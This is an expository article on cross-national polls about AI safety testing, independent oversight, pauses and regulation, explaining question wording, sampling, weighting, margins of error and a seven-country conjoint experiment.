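# Cross-national polling on AI safety testing and oversight requirements

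## What the surveys ask and who runs them

In cross-national polls on AI safety, people in several countries answer the same questions: whether the law should restrict AI, whether someone should check powerful systems for dangers, whether development should slow down, and who should be in charge of all this. Pollsters were asking about AI in many countries before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. AI Impacts' *Surveys of public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list of such work, includes multi-country surveys going back to 2019. But most of the surveys about safety came after the release. Governments, universities, a consulting firm and news outlets have commissioned them.

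The systems at issue are usually frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Pollsters rarely use that term with respondents, writing "powerful AI", "advanced AI" or just "AI" instead, and the choice matters. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned each respondent one of four things to think about: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI systems in general. If a respondent has just read a description of hiring software and wants it regulated, we learn very little about their views on frontier AI.

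### Five different claims

A headline that reports "support for AI oversight" may refer to any of these:

1. AI needs regulation.
2. Powerful AI should go through safety tests before release.
3. Someone independent of the developer should do the testing.
4. Development should slow down or pause.
5. A particular body deserves trust as the overseer.

The broadest questions ask whether AI needs regulation or careful management. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in seven countries how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". Respondents might agree because they are thinking of job losses, deepfakes, privacy or an AI system that escapes human control, and their answers don't distinguish between these reasons. In early 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (2023) and its academic partners asked 13,350 people in ten European countries and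 the United States an even vaguer question, whether AI needs careful management. That wording doesn't mention government, so people who want companies to manage themselves can also agree.

Survey questions tend to combine testing with independence. For the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* (2023), the polling firm Deltapoll asked people whether "powerful AI should be tested by independent experts to ensure it is safe". Independent testing means that someone other than the developer evaluates an AI system for dangerous behaviour or abilities. A company that tests its own model before release therefore meets only the demand for testing, but Deltapoll's respondents could not ask for testing and independence separately. As the Centre reports it, the question also did not mention release, a legal duty, or what should happen to a system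 that fails. Deltapoll also asked about testing by a government-backed AI safety institute, and respondents' opinions of the government are likely to affect their answers to that question.

Questions about a pause concern whether more powerful AI systems should exist yet, rather than how companies should handle them. In September 2026, the London firm Public First asked people in six countries about a pause for the news outlet Politico. *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, from the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, describes the options. People could say that AI is good enough now and further development should pause to reduce risks, or that development should continue for the sake of further benefits. Because the first option combines support for a pause with the view that AI is already good enough, neither option fits well for someone who thinks today's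 AI is far from good enough but fears what comes next.

Trust in a regulator is separate from support for regulation. In *How People Around the World View AI*, a Pew Research Center study, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) asked whether people trust their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Someone who thinks their government is incompetent can answer "no" and still strongly want rules, while someone else may trust the government because they expect it to leave AI companies alone.

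It's easy to see how a person can accept regulation and reject a halt. Plenty of people want a regulator to check every new medicine and would be appalled by a moratorium on medical research. An American poll shows the same pattern for AI. The advocacy group behind AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Offered mandatory safety standards or no regulation, they chose standards by 78% to 8%. Offered standards or a ban on more powerful systems, they still chose standards, by 66% to 21%. So most of these voters wanted binding rules and preferred them to a prohibition. (A ban is a stronger measure than a slowdown, and some of the people who turned it down might have accepted a short pause.)

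### Agreement items and forced choices

One of the two main ways pollsters put such claims to people is the agreement item, in which respondents rate how far they agree with a single statement. Lundgren and Tallberg's item on regulation is typical, with a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Such items are quick to answer and easy to repeat in later years. Their weakness is that people can agree without weighing lost benefits, delays or expense, because the statement mentions none of them. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads out, a habit that survey researchers class as a response style.

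The 2026 Eurobarometer on the Digital Decade, part of the European Commission's long-running series of opinion surveys, included a forced-choice question, in which respondents had to pick between two options, each with a stated drawback. According to The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026), one option was that AI development should be "carefully regulated to ensure safety", even if developers face some constraints. The other was that development should go ahead with "as few restrictions as possible", even at some risk to safety.

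This wording is better than asking only whether respondents agree, but the two downsides it presents are far from equal. Regulation would burden AI developers, a small and not especially popular group, while leaving them free could endanger anyone. If the pollsters had written "even if this means that new medical uses of AI arrive later", respondents would have had something to lose from regulation too.

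The result also depends on which alternatives the pollster offers. When the AI Policy Institute removed safety standards from the options and left only a temporary ban or no rules at all, voters chose the ban by 63% to 17%. This is better read as a preference for a ban over no rules than as evidence that Americans want to stop AI.

Lundgren and Tallberg compared more than a single pair of options by running a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policy packages whose features vary at random so that researchers can measure the effect of each feature. The packages varied the aim of regulation, who writes it, and whether it applies nationally or internationally, but they did not include testing as a feature.

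### The main cross-national surveys

Seven surveys supply much of the international evidence. Ipsos, a market research company, has published its AI Monitor every year since 2022, covering about 30 countries. The European Commission's *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026) describes the Digital Decade Eurobarometer as annual, and its *2026 State of the Digital Decade package* (2026) dates the latest fieldwork to February and March 2026. Irtafax's Ukrainian news report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) gives the dates and sample sizes of the Politico poll, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) adds that the American part was online.

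| Survey | Sponsor | Fieldwork | Countries | Sample size | Mode | Main questions on AI | China? | Testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deltapoll | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (UK government) | 9–13 October 2023 | 9 | About 1,100 per country | Online | Safety testing, a safety institute, risks and benefits | No | Yes, two agreement items |
| Gillespie and colleagues | University of Melbourne and KPMG | November 2024 to mid-January 2025 | 47 | 48,340 | Online | Trust, use, risks, expectations of regulation | Yes | No item on tests before release |
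| Poushter and colleagues | Pew Research Center | January to June 2025 | 25 | 28,333 outside the US; 3,605 and 5,023 in two US surveys | Phone, face to face or online, by country | Awareness, concern, trust in regulators | No | No |
| Ipsos AI Monitor | Ipsos | Yearly since 2022 | About 30 | About 20,000 or more a year | Online | Feelings about AI products, trust | In some years | No |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | Universities of Gothenburg and Stockholm | December 2025 | 7 | 14,239 | Online | Need for regulation, choice between regulatory packages | Yes | None reported |
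| Public First | Politico (Irtafax) | 13–15 September 2026 | 6 | Over 2,000 per country | Online (US) | Pause or continue, risk of human extinction | No | None reported |
| Digital Decade Eurobarometer | European Commission | February to March 2026 | 27 (EU) | Usually about 1,000 per country | Mainly face to face in 2024 | Careful regulation or few restrictions | No | None reported |

Deltapoll's is the only one of the seven surveys that focused on testing, and it covered nine rich countries, the G7 members plus Singapore and South Korea. The surveys that did include China asked mainly about regulation, trust or the aims of policy rather than testing. Pew asked people in other countries whether they trust China to regulate AI, but did not interview anyone in China. None of these surveys therefore directly shows whether support for testing holds across political systems.

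Other multi-country surveys fill some of the gaps. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) draws on a spring 2024 survey that measured support in 11 countries for an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. That is closer to independent oversight than a general question on regulation, though monitoring products already on sale is different from testing them before release. Public First also ran a larger survey, which GZERO Media (2026) reported in June. It covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Vietnam but not China.

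The sponsors have their own interests, which mostly show in the choice of questions. The British government commissioned Deltapoll ahead of its AI Safety Summit and asked about a government-backed safety institute. The European Commission uses the Eurobarometer to track support for its own digital programme, and AI is one topic among several. Eurobarometer's *The Digital Decade 2025* (2025) also has chapters on the protection of minors and on geo-blocking, the practice of restricting online services by country. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, helped fund the Melbourne study, although the university team states that it did the research independently. These interests help explain why pollsters asked about a safety institute in 2023 and about a pause in September 2026, when some AI executives were themselves calling for a slower pace. They don't mean that anyone tampered with the numbers.

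### Samples, weighting and the margin of error

A poll's results depend on who is in its sample. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew builds its American panel this way, drawing residential addresses at random across the country and inviting people at those addresses to join, so nearly all US adults have a chance of selection. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a poll whose sample was drawn at random from a national voter file, so its population was registered voters rather than all adults.

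An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys, usually for small rewards. The pollster fills quotas from the pool until the sample has, for example, the right number of women over 55. Lundgren and Tallberg used the panel company Dynata, with quotas for age, gender and education. This method is fast, and cheap enough to make a seven-country experiment affordable. But it reaches only people who chose to join, and it excludes people without internet access, which is a problem for a survey about technology. Pew's researchers avoided this gap in India, Kenya and Nigeria by interviewing people face to face, and the Commission's pollsters do much the same in Europe. For Eurobarometer's *The Digital Decade* (2024), interviewers visited people at home in most countries and used video calls only in Czechia, Denmark, Malta and Finland.

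No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the responses, counting some respondents more than others. Suppose 30% of a country's adults have degrees but 60% of the sample do. Each graduate then counts as half a person and each non-graduate as 1.75 people. If 80% of graduates and 60% of non-graduates want AI regulated, support is 72% before weighting and 66% after.

AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes a fuller form of weighting, which matched the sample to the American population on age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and the 2024 presidential vote. The targets came from a government population survey and the official election results. Weighting corrects only for the listed traits, though. If the people who join online panels are unusually relaxed about AI, and no census measures that attitude, the bias remains.

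The margin of error describes how far a percentage might be off simply because chance picked these people and not others. For a simple random sample the usual formula is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share who gave an answer, n is the number of people interviewed, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. Take n = 1,000 and p = 0.5, the value at which the margin is widest. Then p(1−p) is 0.25, divided by 1,000 it is 0.00025, the square root is about 0.0158, and 1.96 times that is 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. If 50% of such a sample want a pause, the pollster reports 50%, plus or minus 3.1. Over many repeated samples, intervals built this way would contain the true figure about 95 times in 100. At p = 0.8 the margin shrinks to 2.5 points. To halve it, the pollster has to interview four times as many people.

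A comparison between two countries is subject to sampling error in both surveys. With 1,000 people in each and opinion near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 points, so a three-point gap between, say, France and Germany could easily be due to chance.

Published margins of error aren't always comparable. Fox News reported ±3 points for 1,002 voters, close to what the simple formula gives for a sample of that size. The AI Policy Institute reported ±4.2 for almost the same number of people, where the formula gives 3.1. Weighting is one common cause of such a difference, because counting some respondents more than others makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.68 for its survey of 1,330 American adults. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sample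 design inflate the variance, and here it raises the margin from 2.7 points to about 3.5. The Politico poll's stated margin of ±2.2 points for 2,000 people matches the simple formula, with nothing added for weighting.

The formula for a margin of error assumes that respondents were selected at random, which is not true of opt-in panels, so the margins published for them are at best a rough guide. A margin of error also does not account for how a question is worded. A poll of 50,000 people can have a very small margin and still mislead if it offers respondents a lopsided pair of options.

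## Support for mandatory testing and independent oversight

A lawmaker writing a testing requirement has to decide who runs the tests, whether they come before or after release, whether developers are legally required to take part, and what happens to a system that fails. Most survey questions specify only some of these details, so respondents make their own assumptions about the rest.

What happens after a product fails a test probably matters most in practice. A manufacturer can go on selling a car that gets a poor crash-test rating, but a medicines regulator can keep a drug off the market. Someone who would like crash-test ratings for AI may therefore not want a licensing agency for it, though both involve independent testing. Requiring proof of safety is stricter still than blocking only systems shown to be dangerous, because it also keeps a system off the market when test results are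 inconclusive.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI. A week later President Trump announced an agreement with technology executives that includes third-party safety assessments, but *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes those measures as voluntary. A poll respondent who favours "independent testing" could be content with either the mandatory or the voluntary approach.

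### Nine countries in October 2023

The most direct cross-national evidence on testing is still the Deltapoll survey for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Most respondents in each of the G7 countries, Singapore and South Korea agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI, from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore. The 17-point gap between Japan and the UK is far too large to be due to chance.

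Support was lower when Deltapoll named a particular tester. Support for a government-backed AI safety institute that would evaluate powerful systems ranged from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy. In Britain it was 62%, 14 points below the share who wanted independent experts to do the testing. Some of those who supported testing by independent experts but not by the institute may distrust anything the government backs. Others may not have known what an AI safety institute was, since no country had one yet.

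The 41% of respondents in Japan who are not counted in the 59% agreeing with testing include both opponents and people who picked the middle of the scale or said they didn't know. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation summarises the results by the share who agreed, so its summary doesn't separate these groups. Another question suggests that many of the 41% may not be opponents. Deltapoll also asked whether "mitigating the risk of extinction should be a global priority", wording close to a public statement that many AI researchers and executives had signed in May 2023. Agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and no more than 13% disagreed in any country. At least 47% of German respondents therefore neither agreed nor disagreed, or had no opinion.

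If the Japanese answers on testing followed a similar pattern, most of that 41% were uncommitted. This is inferred from a different question, but testing by experts is unlikely to have met much more opposition than a statement about human extinction.

The extinction item measures how highly people prioritize the risk, not how likely they think it is, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably agree with it. The September 2026 Politico poll came closer to measuring perceived likelihood. Irtafax reports that 55% to 65% of respondents in each of six countries saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while 22% to 33% thought the risk very low or non-existent. The two sets of figures can't show a trend, because someone may rate the risk as moderate without ranking it alongside nuclear war, or the reverse.

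In nearly all of the nine countries Deltapoll surveyed, more than half of respondents also worried about nearer dangers: people using AI to carry out cyberattacks, AI helping to design biological weapons, and humans losing control of AI. Tests of frontier systems are meant to detect these dangers, so the proposed remedy at least fits the concern.

But people can want AI tested without being pessimistic about it. In Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US, the largest group of respondents thought AI had more risks than benefits. In Italy, Singapore and South Korea, the largest group saw more benefits than risks. Yet Singapore tied with the UK for the highest support for independent testing, and Italy had the highest support for a safety institute, while Japan had the lowest support for both. Across the nine countries, respondents picked detecting crime from surveillance footage and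 diagnosing illness as the most useful applications of AI, and people who expect AI to diagnose their illnesses have good reason to want it tested even if they like the technology.

### An independent authority in eleven countries

In Social Europe, Stefano Sacchi and Gregorio Buzzelli describe a survey of 24,493 people in Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Poland, Sweden, South Korea, the UK and the US. (The article dates the fieldwork to spring 2024 in one place and to "between 2024 and 2025" in another.) Majorities in all 11 countries supported an independent authority to oversee generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images, though the question did not mention tests. Support ranged from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the UK.

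An authority that can regulate presumably has some power over companies, which the independent experts in Deltapoll's poll might not have. But it would not necessarily test anything before release.

Across the two surveys, a country's rank on one question was also a poor guide to its rank on the other. Italy was at the top of Deltapoll's range on the safety institute, three points above Britain, but at the bottom of the other survey's range on the independent authority, some 20 points below Britain. Italians may prefer a body with government backing and Britons one that is independent of government, or the two samples may have differed in some way. A single item is too little evidence to call Italians especially keen on AI oversight or especially cool towards it.

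In the survey's second part, respondents said how strictly the law should regulate workplace AI under different scenarios for jobs and profits. Demand for strict rules was highest when AI destroyed jobs without raising firms' profits, and it fell sharply when new jobs also appeared. Respondents on the left wanted stricter rules than those on the right, but the job scenario affected preferences across the political spectrum, and radical-right voters responded to it as strongly as other voters.

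Sacchi and Buzzelli conclude that the public cares about who gains and loses from AI as well as about existential risk. That seems right, though scenarios that vary jobs and profits can show only that employment matters to people, not that it matters more to them than a biological attack. The finding is also a useful caution about inferring motives from the other polls. Some people who want an independent AI authority want it to protect their jobs, and testing whether a model can help build a weapon would not do that.

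### British and American polls

National polls have used more specific questions about testing and have generally found higher support. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults online for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on the most advanced AI. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports 87% support for "a safety regime for AI development". TIME's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* presented the 87% as support for a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, which is much more specific than ControlAI's wording.

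In the same poll, 82% supported mandatory testing of advanced models by Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up after the Deltapoll fieldwork, and 71% supported a licensing regime. Fifteen months earlier, Deltapoll had found British support for institute testing to be 20 points lower. That gap is larger than the 14-point spread among Deltapoll's nine countries on the same question. British opinion may have changed between the polls, but differences in wording and answer options could also explain the gap.

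A separate British survey produced a similar figure. MLex's *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows* reports that four in five adults want the government to ensure that AI systems are safe by design and to require tests for AI-related harms before release. The figure covers both demands together, so it doesn't show how many adults want the tests in particular.

The American progressive group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. In its *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 76% said yes, 12% said no and 12% were unsure. When Gallup asked who should run safety tests, 72% of Americans said independent experts, well below the 97% who agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules of some kind.

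The highest American figure for testing comes from Verasight, a survey company that paid for its own poll of 1,690 adults in June 2026. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% supported requiring companies to have their most powerful systems reviewed by independent third parties before deployment, including 53% who strongly supported it. The other 11% were opposed. Another 89% wanted companies to publish their safety-test results. Support was 80% for letting the federal government block the release of a system "found to pose a risk". (A companion report, Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), gives 81%, presumably a matter of rounding.)

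The question about blocking is an easy one because "found to pose a risk" implies that someone has already established the danger. In practice, the developer and the government may well disagree about whether a system is dangerous. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in such disputes, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies, and 35% were not sure. So a large share of the people who would let the government stop a risky system hesitate or say no when the risk itself is disputed.

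The *National Tracking Poll* (2026), commissioned by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and conducted by the research firm Morning Consult, surveyed 750 Republican voters in May 2026, so its results do not describe Americans in general. Given three options, 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, 17% preferred that companies test their own systems voluntarily, and 12% wanted no testing standards at all. The AI Policy Institute reports a similar preference among likely voters from all parties, who favored required review over voluntary review by 65% to 22%. These forced choices are more informative for a lawmaker than the 89% support for compulsory review in Verasight's poll, because someone could support compulsory review and still think voluntary testing good enough.

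In the ARI poll, 81% of voters also thought that if national security experts determined that a new system posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat, the government should have the authority to delay its release until developers had dealt with the risk. On another question, 41% chose requiring the government to approve systems as safe before they reach the public, and 50% chose a mandatory safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's for new medicines. That agency's review also ends in approval or refusal, so the two options largely overlap, and it is hard to tell from the answers how many of these voters want a government veto.

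The table sets out what each of the main questions specified.

| Survey question | Who tests or reviews | Before release? | Legal duty? | Can failure stop release? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation: expert testing | Independent experts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 59–76% in nine countries |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation: safety institute | Government-backed institute | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 51–65% in nine countries |
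| Social Europe: AI authority | Independent authority, no tests mentioned | Not stated | Implied | Not stated | About 60% to over 80% in 11 countries |
| ControlAI: mandatory testing | Government institute | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | 82% of British adults |
| TIME: proof of safety | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Implied | 87% of British adults |
| Demand Progress: proof of safety | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Implied | 76% of US adults |
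| Verasight: outside review | Independent third parties | Yes | Yes | Not stated | 89% of US adults |
| Verasight: power to block | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Yes | 80% of US adults |
| ARI: required testing | Independent testers | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | 71% of US Republican voters |
| ARI: power to delay | National security experts | Yes | Not stated | Yes, until developers address the risk | 81% of US Republican voters |

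### How 59% and 89% can come from similar publics

Support for testing AI was 59% in Deltapoll's survey of Japan and 89% in Verasight's survey of the United States, but nationality can't explain the whole gap. Deltapoll also polled Americans, and its highest figure was 76%, so its American figure was at least 13 points below Verasight's, even though the two surveys' questions sound alike.

The answer options probably explain much of this. Verasight offered four answers, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", with no neutral or "don't know" option. Agreement and disagreement with Deltapoll's extinction statement were both low, which implies that its respondents could give a neutral or "don't know" answer.

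Suppose that in some country 59% of adults favour independent testing, 7% oppose it and 34% have no firm view. A poll that lets the last group say so reports 59% support. A poll that makes everyone choose, if the undecided lean the same way as everybody else, reports

59 / (59 + 7) ≈ 0.89, or 89%.

The 7% opposed is an assumption. If opposition were instead 13%, the maximum for disagreement with Deltapoll's extinction statement, the second poll would report 82%. Undecided respondents might also lean differently from the rest. Still, the same calculation gives a similar result on real data. Leaving out the "unsure" respondents in Demand Progress's poll would raise its 76% support for proof of safety to 86%.

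Many people in Verasight's survey said they were unsure or didn't know enough when a question gave them that option. Besides the 35% who were unsure who should settle safety disputes, 33% said they didn't know enough to judge the regulations that AI companies had proposed. And 56% were not familiar enough with a dispute between the government and the AI company Anthropic to say which of them they trusted more to judge whether a model was safe. Some of these people must be among the 89% who supported independent review. Their support may be sincere, but for many of them it probably isn't strong.

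The wording also differs. Deltapoll asked whether experts should test powerful AI and did not mention companies. Verasight asked about imposing a requirement on AI companies, and respondents were suspicious of those companies: 43% thought the industry's own regulatory proposals were mainly for its own benefit, and only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Within a single American sample, the AI Policy Institute found that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how it described the policy. The roughly three years between the Deltapoll and Verasight surveys may also explain some of the difference.

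None of this explains why Japan was 17 points below Britain when Deltapoll asked the same question in both countries in the same week. The gap could reflect a real difference in opinion, a difference in how people use the scale, or both.

### Gaps in the direct evidence

There is little direct cross-national evidence on testing. Deltapoll's two items are three years old and cover nine countries. Adding the survey on an independent authority brings the total to 14 countries, all rich and nearly all liberal democracies. The clearest exception is Singapore, where one party has governed since independence. The 76% support for testing there is a hint that support can be just as high under a different kind of political system, but it comes from a single online sample in a small and unusually wealthy state. Neither survey included China, where researchers have asked about mandatory safety frameworks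 in separate studies.

Newer surveys have reached more people but asked vaguer questions. The National's *Mena leads world in AI jobs optimism as calls for regulation grow* (2026) reports on a study by the Future Investment Initiative Institute, a Saudi-based non-profit, which surveyed more than 61,000 people in 32 countries, including Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Morocco. It found that 85% wanted a global framework to ensure more human oversight of AI. Human oversight could include a treaty, a ban on fully automated hiring or a testing regime, so the result suggests broad support for rules but is weak evidence about support for testing.

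YouGov asked people in seven EU countries whether effective regulation mattered more than the free development of technologies such as AI, and Euronews (2025) reported the results in November. In Spain, 73% put regulation first, the highest share of the seven, and between 11% and 20% across the countries preferred free development. The survey did not cover what the regulation should contain.

Many of the more pointed questions come from organisations with a stake in the answer. The sponsors include the British government and four groups that campaign for stronger rules: ControlAI, Demand Progress, ARI and the AI Policy Institute. Question order can push answers in the direction a sponsor wants. In the Demand Progress results, the item on proving safety comes directly after one about AI developing weapons or blackmailing its users. ARI opened by asking Republican voters how worried they were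 about terrorists and hostile governments exploiting AI, then told them President Trump was considering federal testing before asking whether they supported it.

Sponsorship can't fully explain the high figures, however. Verasight has no obvious interest in AI policy, and its 89% is higher than the support for proof of safety in either advocacy group's poll. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 American adults in late September 2026, a "vast majority" favoured requiring companies to meet independent safety benchmarks even if that slowed development, according to Claims Journal. But slower development is a mild drawback to name in the question when nearly eight in ten respondents said they wanted AI development to slow down or stop anyway. A harder question would describe tests that are expensive, delay useful products and still miss some dangers, and ask whether the law should require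 them.

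## Safety or innovation: a choice experiment in seven countries

Support for rules falls when pollsters mention that the rules could hurt the economy. Kuo and Gallego (2023), in *Public Support for technology regulation*, surveyed about 3,500 people in each of five EU countries on six policies, most of them about technology at work. One policy would give trade unions or workers more power over whether firms adopt new technologies. One group of respondents read only that description. A second group also read that the policy could protect older and less educated workers, a third that it could reduce economic growth and make their country less competitive, and a fourth read both arguments. The warning about growth lowered agreement, while the point about protecting workers raised it only slightly, so the warning had the stronger effect on people who read both.

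Those policies concerned jobs and online businesses rather than dangerous AI, but AI regulation seems to follow the same pattern. In *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo gave people in China, Germany, India, Japan, the UK and the US arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it, and alternatives to government rules. In most of the policy areas they tested in 2024, mentioning the costs reduced support more than the other arguments did.

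Agreement items usually include no trade-offs, so they tend to overstate firm support. Someone who would stop supporting an AI safety requirement at the first mention of slower growth can give the same answer as someone who would support it despite almost any drawback.

A conjoint experiment asks people to choose between options. Marketing firms have long used the method to find out which features sell a product, and *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) traces it to a 1964 paper by Luce and Tukey. *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) was an early application to AI. In 2019, Ehret showed 932 people in Germany, the UK, India, Chile and China pairs of algorithms and asked which one should be prohibited. The algorithms varied on seven features, including whether they discriminated and how likely they were to put the respondent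 out of work. Both economic and ethical features affected people's choices. But the comparisons between countries are rough because each country had fewer than 200 respondents on average.

Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment had about 15 times as many respondents as Ehret's, with just over 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. The choices it gave them were much less concrete.

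### What a respondent saw

Each respondent went through three domains in random order: AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The policing section, for example, began by mentioning facial recognition in public spaces and tools that predict where crime might occur. It went on to say that some people see these as a way to improve efficiency and security, while others worry about bias, over-policing and privacy. The respondent then saw a small table with two proposals for regulating AI in policing. One possible pairing, with the row labels shortened, was:

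| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthens | technological innovation in AI | people's safety against AI harms |
| Developed by | government authorities | technology firms |
| Applies at the | international level | international level |

The respondent had to pick one proposal, with no option for "neither" or "don't know", and then rated each from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Neither proposal offers safety rules written by a government, so someone who wants both and chooses Proposal 2 has put safety ahead of government control, at least in this instance.

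We can't tell from a single choice which feature decided it, but each person made nine such choices, three per domain, for a total of 128,151 across the sample. A computer assigned the features at random, so proposals that promised safety were no more likely than the others to come from governments or to apply internationally. Any consistent difference in how often people chose them must therefore come from the promise of safety.

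### From 56% to 61%

Lundgren and Tallberg's main measure is the marginal mean, the share of proposals with a given feature that respondents chose:

marginal mean of a feature = E[Y | the proposal has that feature]

Here Y is 1 if the respondent chose the proposal and 0 if not, and E is the average over all the proposals with that feature, whatever their other features were. Because respondents chose one proposal from each pair, the overall average is 50%, and a feature that made no difference would also score 50%.

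Across the seven countries, respondents were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose safety proposals than innovation proposals, which corresponds to marginal means of about 56% for safety and 44% for innovation.

It would be easy to read this as 56% of people preferring safety, but that understates the preference, because in many pairs both proposals had the same aim. There were eight possible proposals, and the software never showed two identical ones together. Of the seven that could appear beside a given proposal, three shared its aim, which is 3/7 or about 43%. In a pair with two safety proposals, the respondent chose one and rejected the other, so the score for safety was 50% whatever the respondent wanted. If s is the share who chose safety when the two aims differed, then

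56.3% = (0.43 × 50%) + (0.57 × s), which gives s ≈ 61%.

Lundgren and Tallberg do not report this figure, which is calculated from the published estimates. When the choice was between safety and innovation, about three in five respondents picked safety. This is a clear preference, but well below the 80% or 90% support found with some agree-or-disagree questions.

The preference was similar in all three domains, at 12 points in the workplace and in policing and 14 in warfare. It was stronger among people who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity, who thought its consequences were unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly. Lundgren and Tallberg had preregistered these predictions (published them in advance), so they can't have searched the data for subgroups that happened to differ.

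The other two features mattered much less. Proposals from governments beat those from technology firms by 2.9 points, and international rules beat national ones by the same margin.

The preference for government was also less steady than the preference for safety, which did not change significantly as respondents moved from one domain to the next. Compared with the first domain a respondent saw, the preference for government was 4.0 points stronger in the second and 2.9 points stronger in the third. Since the average was 2.9 points, the preference in the first domain must have been under one point. So people had almost no preference between governments and firms until they had made a few choices.

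The order of the proposals clearly affected respondents' choices, which suggests that many didn't have strong views about what they were reading and probably chose casually. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* warns that reversing the order of two proposals may change which one people pick. Here, respondents chose Proposal 1 in 55.8% of pairs, so coming first gave a proposal an 11.6-point advantage, almost as much as promising safety did. This doesn't bias the results, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions.

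### Large differences between countries

The table gives the gap for each feature in percentage points. A minus sign means people leaned towards firms or national rules, and "n.s." marks gaps not statistically significant at the 95% level. The last column gives the result of the calculation above for each country.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national | Chose safety when the aims differed (calculated) |
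|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 69% |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 68% |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 (n.s.) | 65% |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 (n.s.) | 7.0 | 62% |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 | 58% |
| India | 3.0 (n.s.) | 1.6 (n.s.) | 5.4 | 53% |
| China | 1.3 (n.s.) | 10.5 | −4.0 | 51% |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 61% |

Safety came out ahead in every country, but only narrowly in India and China. The weighted estimates for both countries just miss statistical significance, with 95% margins of error of about 3.2 points for India and 1.4 for China. Without the survey weights, both are significant. I don't think significance matters much here, because even if a larger sample confirmed that 51% of Chinese respondents preferred safety, the public would still be almost evenly split.

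The seven-country average doesn't show this because each country has about equal weight in it. India and China have most of the seven countries' combined population, so weighting by population would more than halve the average.

Respondents who click at random push every result towards 50%, which can make a public look indifferent. But careless answering can't be the main explanation for China, where respondents preferred government over firms more strongly than in any other country. They were telling the proposals apart, but the aim of the rules made little difference to them. Indians, similarly, had a significant preference for international rules.

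The results from China also show that agreement with regulation is a poor measure of people's priorities. Before the experiment, the same respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation. China had the highest average, 5.59 out of 7, and Britain's was 5.54, so the two publics look alike on this question. But in the experiment, Britain had the strongest preference for safety and China the weakest. The results are compatible, since someone can want AI regulated in order to help the industry grow.

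People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred that government develop the rules. Brazilians slightly favoured firms, and South Africans leaned the same way, though not significantly. In both countries, the lean towards firms appeared in the workplace domain but not in policing or warfare.

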